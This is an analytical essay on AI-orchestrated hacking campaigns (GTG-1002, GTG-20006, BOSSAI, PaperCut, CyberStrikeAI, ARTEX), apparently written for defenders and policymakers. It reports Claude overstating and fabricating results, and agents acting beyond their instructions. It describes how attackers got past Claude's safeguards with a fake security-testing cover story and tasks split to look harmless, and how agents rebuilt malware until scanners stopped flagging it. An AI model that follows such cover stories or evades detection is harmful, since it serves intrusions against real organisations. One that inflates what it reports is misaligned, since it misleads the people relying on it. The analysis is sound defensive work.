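In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into computer networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attacks succeeded, and a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database puts the number at up to four.

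GTG-1002 had Claude do most of the hacking, whereas Black Basta used ChatGPT for small jobs. People chose GTG-1002's targets, approved the riskiest steps and built the system that directed Claude.

### How the group divided the work

The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. It built an orchestration framework around the tool, which is software that splits an attack into tasks, assigns them to separate Claude agents, tracks progress and starts the next step. One agent might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords. The framework ran attacks on several targets at once and kept a separate record of each, so work on a target could resume after a break of several days.

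Most of the hacking tools were free programs that security testers also use. The group put its own programming work into connecting them to Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and took intensive human work. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

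It is less clear who divided the attacks into tasks. The full report says the framework used Claude to do it, but Anthropic's shorter summary says the attackers did. Both could be true if people fixed the order of the stages and Claude worked out the tasks within each one. In that case, people would have supplied some of the coordination in advance by writing it into software, much as Stuxnet's makers had to write decisions about later steps into the worm.

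Dividing the work also helped to hide it. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing a client's defenses, and each task looked harmless by itself. They spread the tasks over many accounts. Conti had hidden the purpose of their work from its programmers in much the same way.

As it worked, Claude recorded what it had found, stolen and tried, so a new operator could take over by reading the files. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, which kept spying after the first round of theft. People staffed those teams and decided which networks were worth handing over. Because Claude wrote the files, Anthropic could presumably read them too, which made them a security risk, as internal chat logs had been for Conti and Black Basta.

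### What the operators still decided

An approval point is when an AI-run operation waits for a human decision. GTG-1002's operators had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and later the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network. They also made the final choice of what data to take and keep. The first approval probably mattered most for secrecy, because strangers scan networks on the internet all the time, whereas a break-in gives the victim something to investigate.

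Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six critical decisions. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Klein said the operators mostly gave short replies such as "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?" A short reply can still be an act of command, since "Don't continue" would have stopped an attack. But an operator who spends two minutes on a decision depends heavily on the model's account of the situation.

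Claude made many smaller choices between approvals. It worked out which passwords opened which systems, decided what to try next and sorted stolen documents by intelligence value. In one of Anthropic's examples, the theft of a database, it also created a hidden account for getting back in, and the operator reviewed the work only at the end. A defender who found the account would know that someone had broken in, so creating it was a decision about operational security, which the operator seems to have left to Claude.

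### How many operations one person could supervise

Anthropic reports how long Claude and the operator each spent on two sequences of work. The table adds the operator's share of the time and the number of such sequences that one person could supervise at once. That number is at most (a + h)/h, where a is the time Claude works before it waits for the operator and h is the time the operator then needs.

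| Sequence | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share | Sequences per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% | 25–31 |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% | 19–25 |

The calculation pairs the shortest run with the shortest review and the longest run with the longest review. If Claude's shortest run needed the longest review, one person could supervise only seven sequences of either kind. In practice, one person could supervise fewer sequences than the table shows, because it also assumes that no two reviews fall due at once and that the operator can switch between 20 or 30 foreign networks without mixing them up.

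Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10 to 20 percent. If that were a share of time, one person could supervise only five to ten operations. The difference may come from what Anthropic counted. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He described the 80 to 90 percent done by Claude as a share of the campaign's tasks. The first sequence in the table has five tasks for Claude and one human review, so the human share of tasks is 17 percent. The second has nine steps and one review, so the share is 10 percent, and both figures fit Anthropic's range. But this count gives a two-minute approval the same weight as an hour of scanning.

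Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten people would work about 800 hours in the roughly two weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign. By labor alone, the campaign falls well short of OC3, RAND's level for criminal syndicates, which involves 5,000 hours or more. That is an odd result for a group that had a state sponsor, a private network for disguising the source of its traffic, and other teams waiting to use its access.

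The approvals took little time. Even if all 30 targets had needed six decisions of 20 minutes each, the total would be 60 hours, or a week and a half of one person's work. Building the framework may have taken much longer. If it took 500 hours, an invented figure equal to about three months of one programmer's work, that would be almost 17 hours per target, compared with at most two hours of approvals. Counting only supervision can therefore make an operation look like less work than it was. The hours per target would fall if the group used the framework again.

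### Checking what Claude reported

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also claimed to have succeeded when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its claims before relying on them.

Anthropic has not published how often this happened, so we can only illustrate its effect on the operator's time. In the first sequence, an operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour run can supervise 25 runs at once. Adding half an hour of checking to each run reduces that to seven runs and raises the operator's share of the time to 14 percent. That is within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent, so checking could explain the difference as well as counting tasks does.

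Some of this checking is easy to automate. A program can test whether a password works, although each failed attempt leaves a trace that the victim's security staff might notice. Deciding whether a document is secret or has been public for years takes someone who knows the target, such as one of the country analysts Smeets includes in a cyber force.

The approval points thus let people decide whether to take a risk and gave them a chance to catch Claude's mistakes. A more reliable model would reduce the need to check for mistakes, but it would not settle whether breaking into another country's government is worth the risk of being caught. A state is likely to want a person to be accountable for that decision.

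### How the group was caught

Anthropic runs automated systems that look for signs of hacking in how people use Claude. One of these systems led Anthropic's staff to investigate within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, the staff worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts they found and notified the affected organizations.

At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) The volume of work made the framework useful to the group, but it also gave Anthropic more activity to notice. The group had deceived Claude with a story about security testing, but the attack went on for so long that it eventually triggered detection.

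Like the SolarWinds attackers, the group kept its work on each victim separate. But all its requests went to Anthropic, which could connect tasks that looked harmless individually. The victims could not, since each saw only the attack on itself. Vineeta Sangaraju of the software company Black Duck asked in SecureWorld how a typical business would spot such an intrusion if Anthropic needed more than a week to reconstruct it.

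The operators' working hours were also a clue to who they were. Klein told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Claude could have worked through the night, but a task that reached an approval point at seven in the evening would have had to wait 14 hours for an operator to return. The approval points therefore probably helped reveal the group's office hours. Hours are easy to fake, and Klein said the company also relied on other evidence, including overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of known Chinese groups.

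Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have done better to build its own system than to use a closely monitored American one. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Graham has a simpler explanation. He thinks the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. The group also took trouble to disguise its traffic, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to be caught.

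Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but may not have stopped the spying. Any team that had already received access to a victim's network could have kept that access until the victim cut it off.

### Doubts about evidence, novelty and autonomy

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that organizations can search for in their own networks. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. That helps the defenders who received them, but it doesn't let the public check Anthropic's account.

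Public confirmation is still limited. Anthropic has not named the victims. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalog of hacking techniques, lists a "likely China nexus", but it draws on Anthropic's account. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence. Graham repeated the main claims under oath, but he also used the case to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, so Anthropic had both a commercial and a policy interest in the story.

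Beaumont's other complaint was that the techniques were all off the shelf. Anthropic doesn't dispute this, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace described the AI as "a smart coordinator for standard offensive tools", which let an operator give instructions in plain language instead of writing scripts. If he is right, Claude mainly contributed speed and coordination, and a test that scored only the difficulty of Claude's exploits would have left out much of what the group gained.

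The doubts about autonomy are harder to answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. The time figures show how often people stepped in, but only for two examples, which Anthropic chose.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is the share of the work that Claude did, and it does not measure how often Claude complied with a request or got a result right. CyberScoop also reports that researchers at New York University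 had already done something comparable earlier in 2025, when they built a similar framework and automated much of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT.

Since then, models have done more with less help, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed. This makes the campaign easier to believe, but it doesn't show how much Claude did alone in September 2025.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

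Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE's catalog, and recorded 13,873 actions. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat posed by the user (including intent and skill), up to 35 for the model's ability to help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

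Most of the users wanted help with preparation. The most common activity was developing tools, mainly malware, at 69 percent of users. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network). These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

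Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation between accounts. The number of techniques did no better, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, the way attackers link techniques into a largely automatic operation, separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

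That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it across the sample. MITRE's catalog has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues had no count of it to compare with the scores. Their main evidence for the conclusion is GTG-1002 itself. The link between lateral movement and high scores is also unsurprising, because the scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

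The correlation of 0.28 also depends on how well the study measured skill. Claude graded skill from each user's prompts and use of tools, and an expert who types "Yes, continue" shows little evidence of it. Errors in the grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid notice, as well as attackers who run models on their own computers. The study also treats each account as one attacker, although Graham said that GTG-1002 used many accounts.

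The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly even if one part is missing. A novice who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit would get a high score, and so would someone who writes working malware but never uses it. This scoring makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it also makes a weak link between skill and score poor evidence of how much skill an attacker needs to carry out an operation.

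GTG-1002 needed skill, because its framework took hard, specialized work to build. Attackers who can download a framework may need less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

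## GTG-20006: AI used to keep an espionage operation undetected

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a group of hackers who used Claude to spy on governments, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Like GTG-1002, the group had Claude help with the break-ins. It also built workflows that handed part of its operational security to AI agents, which checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware if they had.

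Anthropic described the case in September 2026. It says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers who the US and British governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The same service had given up access to most of its SolarWinds victims to stay hidden.

### How firm the link to the SVR is

Most of the public evidence comes from the group's attack on hotel Wi-Fi, which Microsoft (2026) described on July 31 under the name CaptiveCrunch. The hackers got into the systems that hotels and conference centers use to log guests in to the internet, then sent guests to fake sign-in pages and fake software updates. Microsoft blames a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because the techniques and the choice of victims resemble that group's earlier work.

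Eight days earlier, the security company ReliaQuest had suspected a different Russian agency, the GRU. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues thought the methods looked like those of APT28, a GRU hacking group that had hijacked home and office routers in much the same way. They did not name APT28 as the attacker, because they had found no shared servers or code.

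Microsoft probably had more evidence, but its attribution also relies on similarities. Microsoft thanked Anthropic for help with the investigation, and Anthropic then cited public reporting, so the two companies' conclusions don't independently confirm each other. The SVR is still the most likely sponsor.

Anthropic also argues that AI has made an attacker's sophistication a poor clue to who the attacker is. If so, both skilled and unskilled groups become a little harder to identify, even if they take no extra precautions.

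### What the group took and who did the work

Anthropic found more than 20 organizations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. This figure is not a count of successful break-ins, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" that many. Twenty is also a loose minimum, since the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations alone.

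The group is confirmed to have taken email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, the suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice.

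The operators used AI at every stage. Workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks under the operators' direction and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

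Anthropic reports that people still made each targeting decision, and that in the phishing work the operator stepped in mainly to refine the saved instructions that drove the workflows. Most of the human labor therefore seems to have gone into choosing targets and maintaining the system. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had to approve each attack as it moved from one stage to the next.

### The cycle of detection and rebuilding

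Spies have long written their own malware, used it until security companies learned to recognize it, and then written a replacement. GTG-20006 automated the replacement step. Its AI agents monitored whether known security products were detecting its tools. When a product flagged a tool, the agents changed it, rebuilt it and checked again. They were meant to repeat this until no product flagged it. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers for the next attack.

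Anthropic does not say how long a cycle lasted, how many cycles there were or how many times a person intervened. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026, so they ran for at least five months before its July report. That timeline doesn't establish when the rebuilding began or how well it worked without human help.

ReversingLabs, a company that analyzes malware, offers some outside evidence. In 25 days it received five versions of the small program that fetches the rest of the malware, but it could not tell whether AI had produced them.

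A human programmer could have kept up that pace. If each version took an eight-hour day to write (a made-up figure), using AI for all five would have saved 40 hours of work, which is trivial for an intelligence service. The agents may have made and discarded many more versions that never reached ReversingLabs. Even so, the main benefit was probably speed, since the group didn't have to wait for a programmer to be free.

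### Whether AI shifts the cost to defenders

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders. A new detection used to slow attackers down because they had to rebuild their tools. With AI, attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around a detection faster than defenders can produce and distribute one.

A calculation shows when this matters. Suppose defenders take time d to recognize each new version of the malware, and attackers then take time r to replace it. The malware goes unrecognized for a share d/(d + r) of the time. The times in the table are invented.

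| Time defenders need | Unrecognized if rebuilding takes two days | Unrecognized if rebuilding takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Six days | 75% | 99% |
| One hour | 2% | 50% |

Fast defenders lose much more of their advantage than slow defenders, who already failed to recognize the malware most of the time. But the formula assumes that defenders have to start again with every version, and often they don't. ReversingLabs found only two variants of the code in its five files, so a defender who looked for similar code had to respond twice instead of the five times needed to look for the exact files.

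Defenders can also look for what malware does. Microsoft lists detections for actions such as tampering with antivirus software or arranging to run at startup, and a rebuilt version that still does these things can trigger them. But Microsoft found that one of the group's tools avoided a behavior-based detection as well. Microsoft doesn't report how often its detections worked, and it sells the product that contains them. Anthropic limits part of its argument to "static detections", which recognize known files or code.

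Some defenses don't depend on recognizing the malware. According to Capraro and colleagues, a company can stop the hotel attack by requiring its laptops to send all their traffic through an encrypted connection to the company's own network. The company only has to set this up once, however many versions of the malware the attackers build.

Nobody has published the figures needed to settle the question. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Hotel Wi-Fi Pushes Fake Updates to Deliver Surveillance Malware* (2026) notes that the public reports don't show how often a redirected guest ended up with a compromised computer or account. Anthropic's claim is plausible for defenders who rely on lists of known files, but it remains a prediction for other defenders.

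The hackers' return after the July reports also suggests that their access to the companies that manage hotel Wi-Fi mattered more than their ability to rebuild malware. Cybernews' *Russian hackers found in hotel chain WiFis, targeting travelers* reports that they came back with new web addresses and servers. Microsoft thought they had probably done this so quickly because they still had access to those companies. Security researchers at Black Lotus Labs linked the campaign to three such companies, which serve seven of the ten largest US hotel chains, and counted at least 70 compromised networks. AI may well have set up the new servers, since the group had workflows for that, but the servers would have been of little use without the access.

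### Decisions outside the cycle

Rebuilding a tool after a security product catches it doesn't undo the alert, and a ministry that finds malware on its systems may start looking for whatever else the attackers left behind. The agents could also respond only to detections they could see, so they couldn't react to a defender who noticed an intruder and quietly watched, as Dutch intelligence did when it followed the GRU team in The Hague for two days before stepping in.

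Someone also has to judge when an attack is too risky, and Anthropic's account doesn't show that AI did this. Capraro and colleagues found that the hotel attack redirected all the web-address lookups they observed, while the GRU's router campaign had picked out particular traffic. They thought this might mean the hotel attacker was less careful.

In the weeks before Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences in Las Vegas, Black Lotus Labs saw activity from a dozen internet addresses in the area. Attendees often have valuable access, but they are also more likely than most travelers to investigate a strange update. The SVR took a similar risk when it hacked FireEye. It isn't known whether a person weighed the risk this time.

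The group also separated parts of the operation poorly. Capraro and colleagues tied four of its web addresses to a single operator, partly because they shared registration details. Microsoft found that one control panel managed the whole hotel campaign. The panel was disguised as ordinary cloud software, and the malware on victims' computers used a matching name. The matching names kept the cover story consistent but also gave investigators a way to connect the malware to the panel.

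Microsoft says all the panel's functions were accessible without a login, but it also describes operator accounts and limits on password guessing. The developers may have built these protections but left a way around them. In any case, an agent could have registered each address under different details, so the lapse shows only that nobody arranged for this work to be done properly, not that AI can't do it.

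AI may even have caused one of the lapses. The script that stole passwords still contained its developer's comments, which explained the purpose of each step and named the Microsoft detections it was meant to avoid. Microsoft suspects that the developer used AI to write the script, partly because the comments were so thorough. Comments like these are useful to colleagues, but Microsoft could also learn from them which of its defenses the attackers were worried about. The attackers could have removed the comments with almost no work.

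The group didn't fully protect its members' identities either. Anthropic learned that one operator, a Russian speaker, used the handle "JackPoterz". It does not say how it learned this, and it has not published a real name. A handle is less damaging than the passports and car registrations that identified GRU officers, but investigators can search for it elsewhere.

### What the group revealed to Anthropic

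The group ran its workflows through Claude, so Anthropic could see much of what the group was trying to hide, including its tools, the instructions for rebuilding them, and organizations it still planned to attack. A security company usually has to reconstruct this information from evidence left after an attack, while an AI provider may be able to warn a target beforehand. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but does not say whether any target received a warning in time.

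The agents could test malware against security products because those products show when they have flagged something. There is no sign that the group had a similar way to check whether Anthropic's investigators had noticed its activity. A refusal from Claude might have been a hint, but a provider can watch an account for some time before banning it.

OpenAI had caught a malware developer in this way a year earlier. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking user who took some security precautions but relied on ChatGPT to debug malware and set up the servers that controlled it. OpenAI said the user's attempt to work faster had "paradoxically" allowed it to stop the operation early, as quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops*.

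Anthropic may not have caught GTG-20006 early. It reported how soon it noticed GTG-1002's attacks, but not GTG-20006's. Microsoft's thanks suggest that Anthropic knew about the activity by the end of July, which could have been months after it began. An AI provider's ability to see attackers' activity doesn't help the victims much if the provider notices it only after the data has been stolen.

Attackers can also make it harder for a provider to identify them. A hacktivist in the same Anthropic report worked for a month using access keys stolen from Claude customers, so that the activity blended in with the customers' own. This hid who was making the requests, but Anthropic could still see the content of the requests and eventually found the campaign. Attackers who buy access through a reseller have to trust the reseller, and one group of resellers secretly passed its customers' requests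 to a different model and stole their login details.

A group that runs a model on its own computers avoids the provider altogether. The best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading commercial ones. A slightly weaker model may also be good enough for rebuilding malware until a scanner stops flagging it, because that task has a clear test of success. GTG-20006's exposure to Anthropic was therefore partly a choice, and other groups may run their own models instead.

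Those groups would not appear in Anthropic's report. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report also leaves out how much misuse the company detects overall. He quotes David Agranovich, a former White House official who now works on security at Google, as pointing out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. Agranovich expects companies to stop publishing such findings unless someone rewards them for it or requires it.

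## One operator directing many agents: BOSSAI and the PaperCut campaign

GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both appear to have worked for states, but in autumn 2026 security companies described two attackers with no known sponsor who each used AI agents against hundreds of organizations. One personally passed work between 12 agents in a system called BOSSAI. The other attacked servers running PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and had the agents keep written records so that the agents needed less help.

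### BOSSAI and its human go-between

Acronis, the security company that named BOSSAI, reported on November 4, 2026, that a single operator had used it against organizations in 11 countries. The operator, who the researchers believe is Taiwanese, used rented processors and open-source tools. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and some carried out the attacks. The agents did not interact, so the operator had to combine their work.

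The operator assigned tasks and followed progress through the chat apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). The operator could run several operations at once and reused saved instructions and notes on targets across campaigns. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, the BOSSAI operator let agents use several of their tools without asking first.

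Having one person direct every agent keeps coordination simple. The operator had only 12 agents to deal with, whereas letting them all exchange messages would have created 66 pairs to keep in agreement. But every result waits for the same person. If the operator takes five minutes to read an agent's result and give it a new task, each agent has to work alone for at least 55 minutes, or others will be left waiting.

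BOSSAI's agents could probably rarely work alone for that long, because they made many mistakes. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but refused to look for security flaws or exploit them. Chinese models also refused, sometimes with a lecture on cyber law. The operator had to use models running on the rented hardware, which were less effective and short of computing power.

The operator still stole a lot of data. The agents got into a Taipei fire department system that held heart readings and ambulance video, and took case records from the city's emergency dispatch system. They collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand, they found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three.

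Acronis's researchers conclude that one person can now run a campaign that used to need a team, and that the activity looks like the work of a state-backed group. The second conclusion is less convincing, because the victims ranged from emergency services to gambling sites. An intelligence service usually has a particular goal, but this operator may have wanted only to break into as many organizations as possible. The operator also had considerable skill, since the researchers say that many professionals are trying to build systems like this one. Santiago Pontiroli, who leads the company's threat research, says in a press release (Acronis, 2026) that AI is helping "capable operators" coordinate more of an attack.

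### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, 2026, PaperCut disclosed two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later another attacker, who probably speaks Russian, set out to exploit them on a large scale. The security company GreyNoise reported in a timeline published that September that the attacker used hundreds of agents, which ran on OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

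The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:45 UTC on August 31. Agents compared the patched version of PaperCut with the old one to find the flaws, and tested their attack on practice servers while the attacker built lists of targets. They broke into a real system, in Australia, just under four hours after starting. A little over two hours later, the attacker had full control of that victim's Windows network. The main campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, the attacker had broken into at least 440 systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Many of the organizations were schools and universities, probably because these are PaperCut's main customers.

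Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the campaign worked, using files from a server that the attacker had left open to the internet. Ordinary scripts did the predictable work of merging target lists, checking which systems were reachable and attacking up to 200 at a time. They could retry failed attacks for up to 100 more rounds. AI seems to have done the work that is harder to script, finding out why an attack had failed, changing the code and choosing which targets to try again.

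One file sorts 291 failures by cause. In 161 cases the attack ran but the expected output never appeared, in 60 a later command failed, and in 56 the server rejected a change to its settings. The other 14 were timeouts and rarer problems. Sorting the failures let the attacker make a separate fix for each group. After one fix changed how the program connected to servers, the next round succeeded against eight more targets.

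The agents kept dated notes on what they had finished, what was blocking them and what to do next. A summary file gave each new session the current state of the campaign. These notes made much of what BOSSAI's operator did in person unnecessary, because one agent could take up another's work without anyone relaying it.

Running so many attacks at once also caused problems. At one point every parallel job tried to use the same network port, so the jobs blocked each other until a change to the program gave each its own port. Another change to the code undid an earlier repair, which a later check restored. The program also counted some attacks as successful because it had found the success message inside its own command. Such mistakes are common in software development, and the attacker's system corrected all three. Blackpoint Cyber could not tell which decisions the AI had made alone, and says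 the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous hacking.

Its account also makes the number of agents less impressive. If ordinary scripts ran the 200 parallel attacks, the 26-second burst shows mainly that software can repeat a finished attack quickly, as it could before AI. Counting each parallel attack as a worker would then overstate the labor, because most of the hours counted would be the same program running repeatedly. That method would give about 6,250 hours of labor in the 31 hours between the launch and the last break-in, which would put the campaign at OC3, RAND's level for criminal syndicates.

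### The hours when nobody was working

GreyNoise's timeline contains one request for the attacker's permission, at 16:04 on the first day, and the next step came less than five minutes later. The attacker also interrupted a long scan. The agent recorded this and planned a quicker first check to shorten the next scan.

The delays were much longer when the attacker wasn't giving instructions. The timeline has no entries between 21:00 on August 31 and 07:00 the next morning, which is midnight to ten o'clock in Moscow. The attacker may have been asleep, although GreyNoise does not say where the person lives or whether there was only one attacker. Everything up to the first complete takeover of a network took six and a quarter hours, and the main campaign started 11 and a half hours after that takeover.

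The same thing happened after the break-ins. Some victims' networks stayed untouched for days, which GreyNoise attributes only to the attacker's inaction. When the attacker did go on to take full control of a network, it took between five and 144 minutes. Faster agents would have made little difference to the networks the attacker had not yet returned to. For this attacker, attention had become scarcer than labor, which a count of labor-hours would not show.

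### Victims in countries the attacker meant to avoid

The attacker had kept a list from earlier campaigns of 28 countries to avoid. GreyNoise's figures still include 20 victims in eight of those countries, or 4.5 percent of all the systems. Nine were in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. The attacker took full control of one South African victim's network.

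GreyNoise calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild" but says it does not know why the agents departed from the list. They may not have disobeyed. The attacker used a free database to match internet addresses to countries, and such databases contain errors. A script may also have used an older target list. Either would be a failure of coordination but would have little to do with AI.

Someone seems to have noticed the mistake, because Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. All four were already among the 28 countries, and together they had 16 of the 20 victims. The instruction could prevent further mistakes, but it came after the break-ins.

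GreyNoise reports no consequences for the attacker. There could have been some, since a criminal who depends on the tolerance of Russian officials has good reason to avoid attacking Russia's neighbors. It is harder to guess why the list included Namibia, and Blackpoint Cyber found no explanation in the files.

Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions even without a faulty list. In a test by AISI, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, including sending malicious files to real people, according to Scientific American. Seventeen of the 19 came from one model, Mythos 5, so the rate depends heavily on which model an attacker uses. At the average rate of 8 percent, an operation of ten runs would have a 57 percent chance of at least one such action, assuming the runs are independent. A criminal attacking hundreds of schools would probably accept that risk, but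 an intelligence service might not want even one unplanned victim in a friendly country.

### Tools that come with the coordination built in

BOSSAI's operator and the PaperCut attacker each built their own system, but others have started from a tool that already divides the work. In October 2026 the security company TrendAI reported on an attacker who used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for testing a network's defenses, to split attacks among 44 agents. The agents searched for weaknesses, exploited them, kept access open, stole data and wrote reports, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). The system could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

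In a short period that October, the attacker tested at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. There was a report on each in the same format, with its own log of evidence, according to NDTV. The uniform reports suggest that the program combined the agents' results automatically, so the operator didn't have to relay them as BOSSAI's operator did. But TrendAI confirmed serious break-ins at only some of the 19 organizations and found no evidence of success at most of them. As far as anyone can tell, the 44 agents therefore achieved less than BOSSAI's 12. The number of agents may mostly reflect how finely a designer has divided the job.

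TrendAI's *Deep Research* compares this case with two others in which AI did less. In one, a person used a model to help plan attacks and build tools. In the other, AI only helped write tools, and the attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. TrendAI is fairly confident from the style of the scripts that this attacker used AI, but has no direct evidence. All three attackers relied mostly on old weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated systems. TrendAI thinks AI changed how many targets they could examine in parallel and how long they could keep going.

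Google described a faster operation in its threat report for the third quarter of 2026. An attacker who seemed to be after money broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organizations' login details in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and changed internet addresses without help, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The traffic came from the first organization's legitimate addresses, which must have made it harder to recognize.

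In the same report, Google says it has not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. The agents may have worked without help for most of the six hours, but the operation was not fully autonomous because a person had obtained the cloud access, set the goal and written the instructions. Google had also found a Chinese espionage group trying to build an automated hacking framework with its Gemini model, and disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it succeeded.

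Reports from November describe ARTEX, an open-source framework that needs less preparation. A programmer released it in July 2026, supposedly for authorized security tests. The operator enters a target and a goal in plain language, and the framework plans the attack, retries when something blocks it and follows several routes at once, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. GTG-1002's members had found building such a framework the hardest part of their campaign, but a year later attackers could download one.

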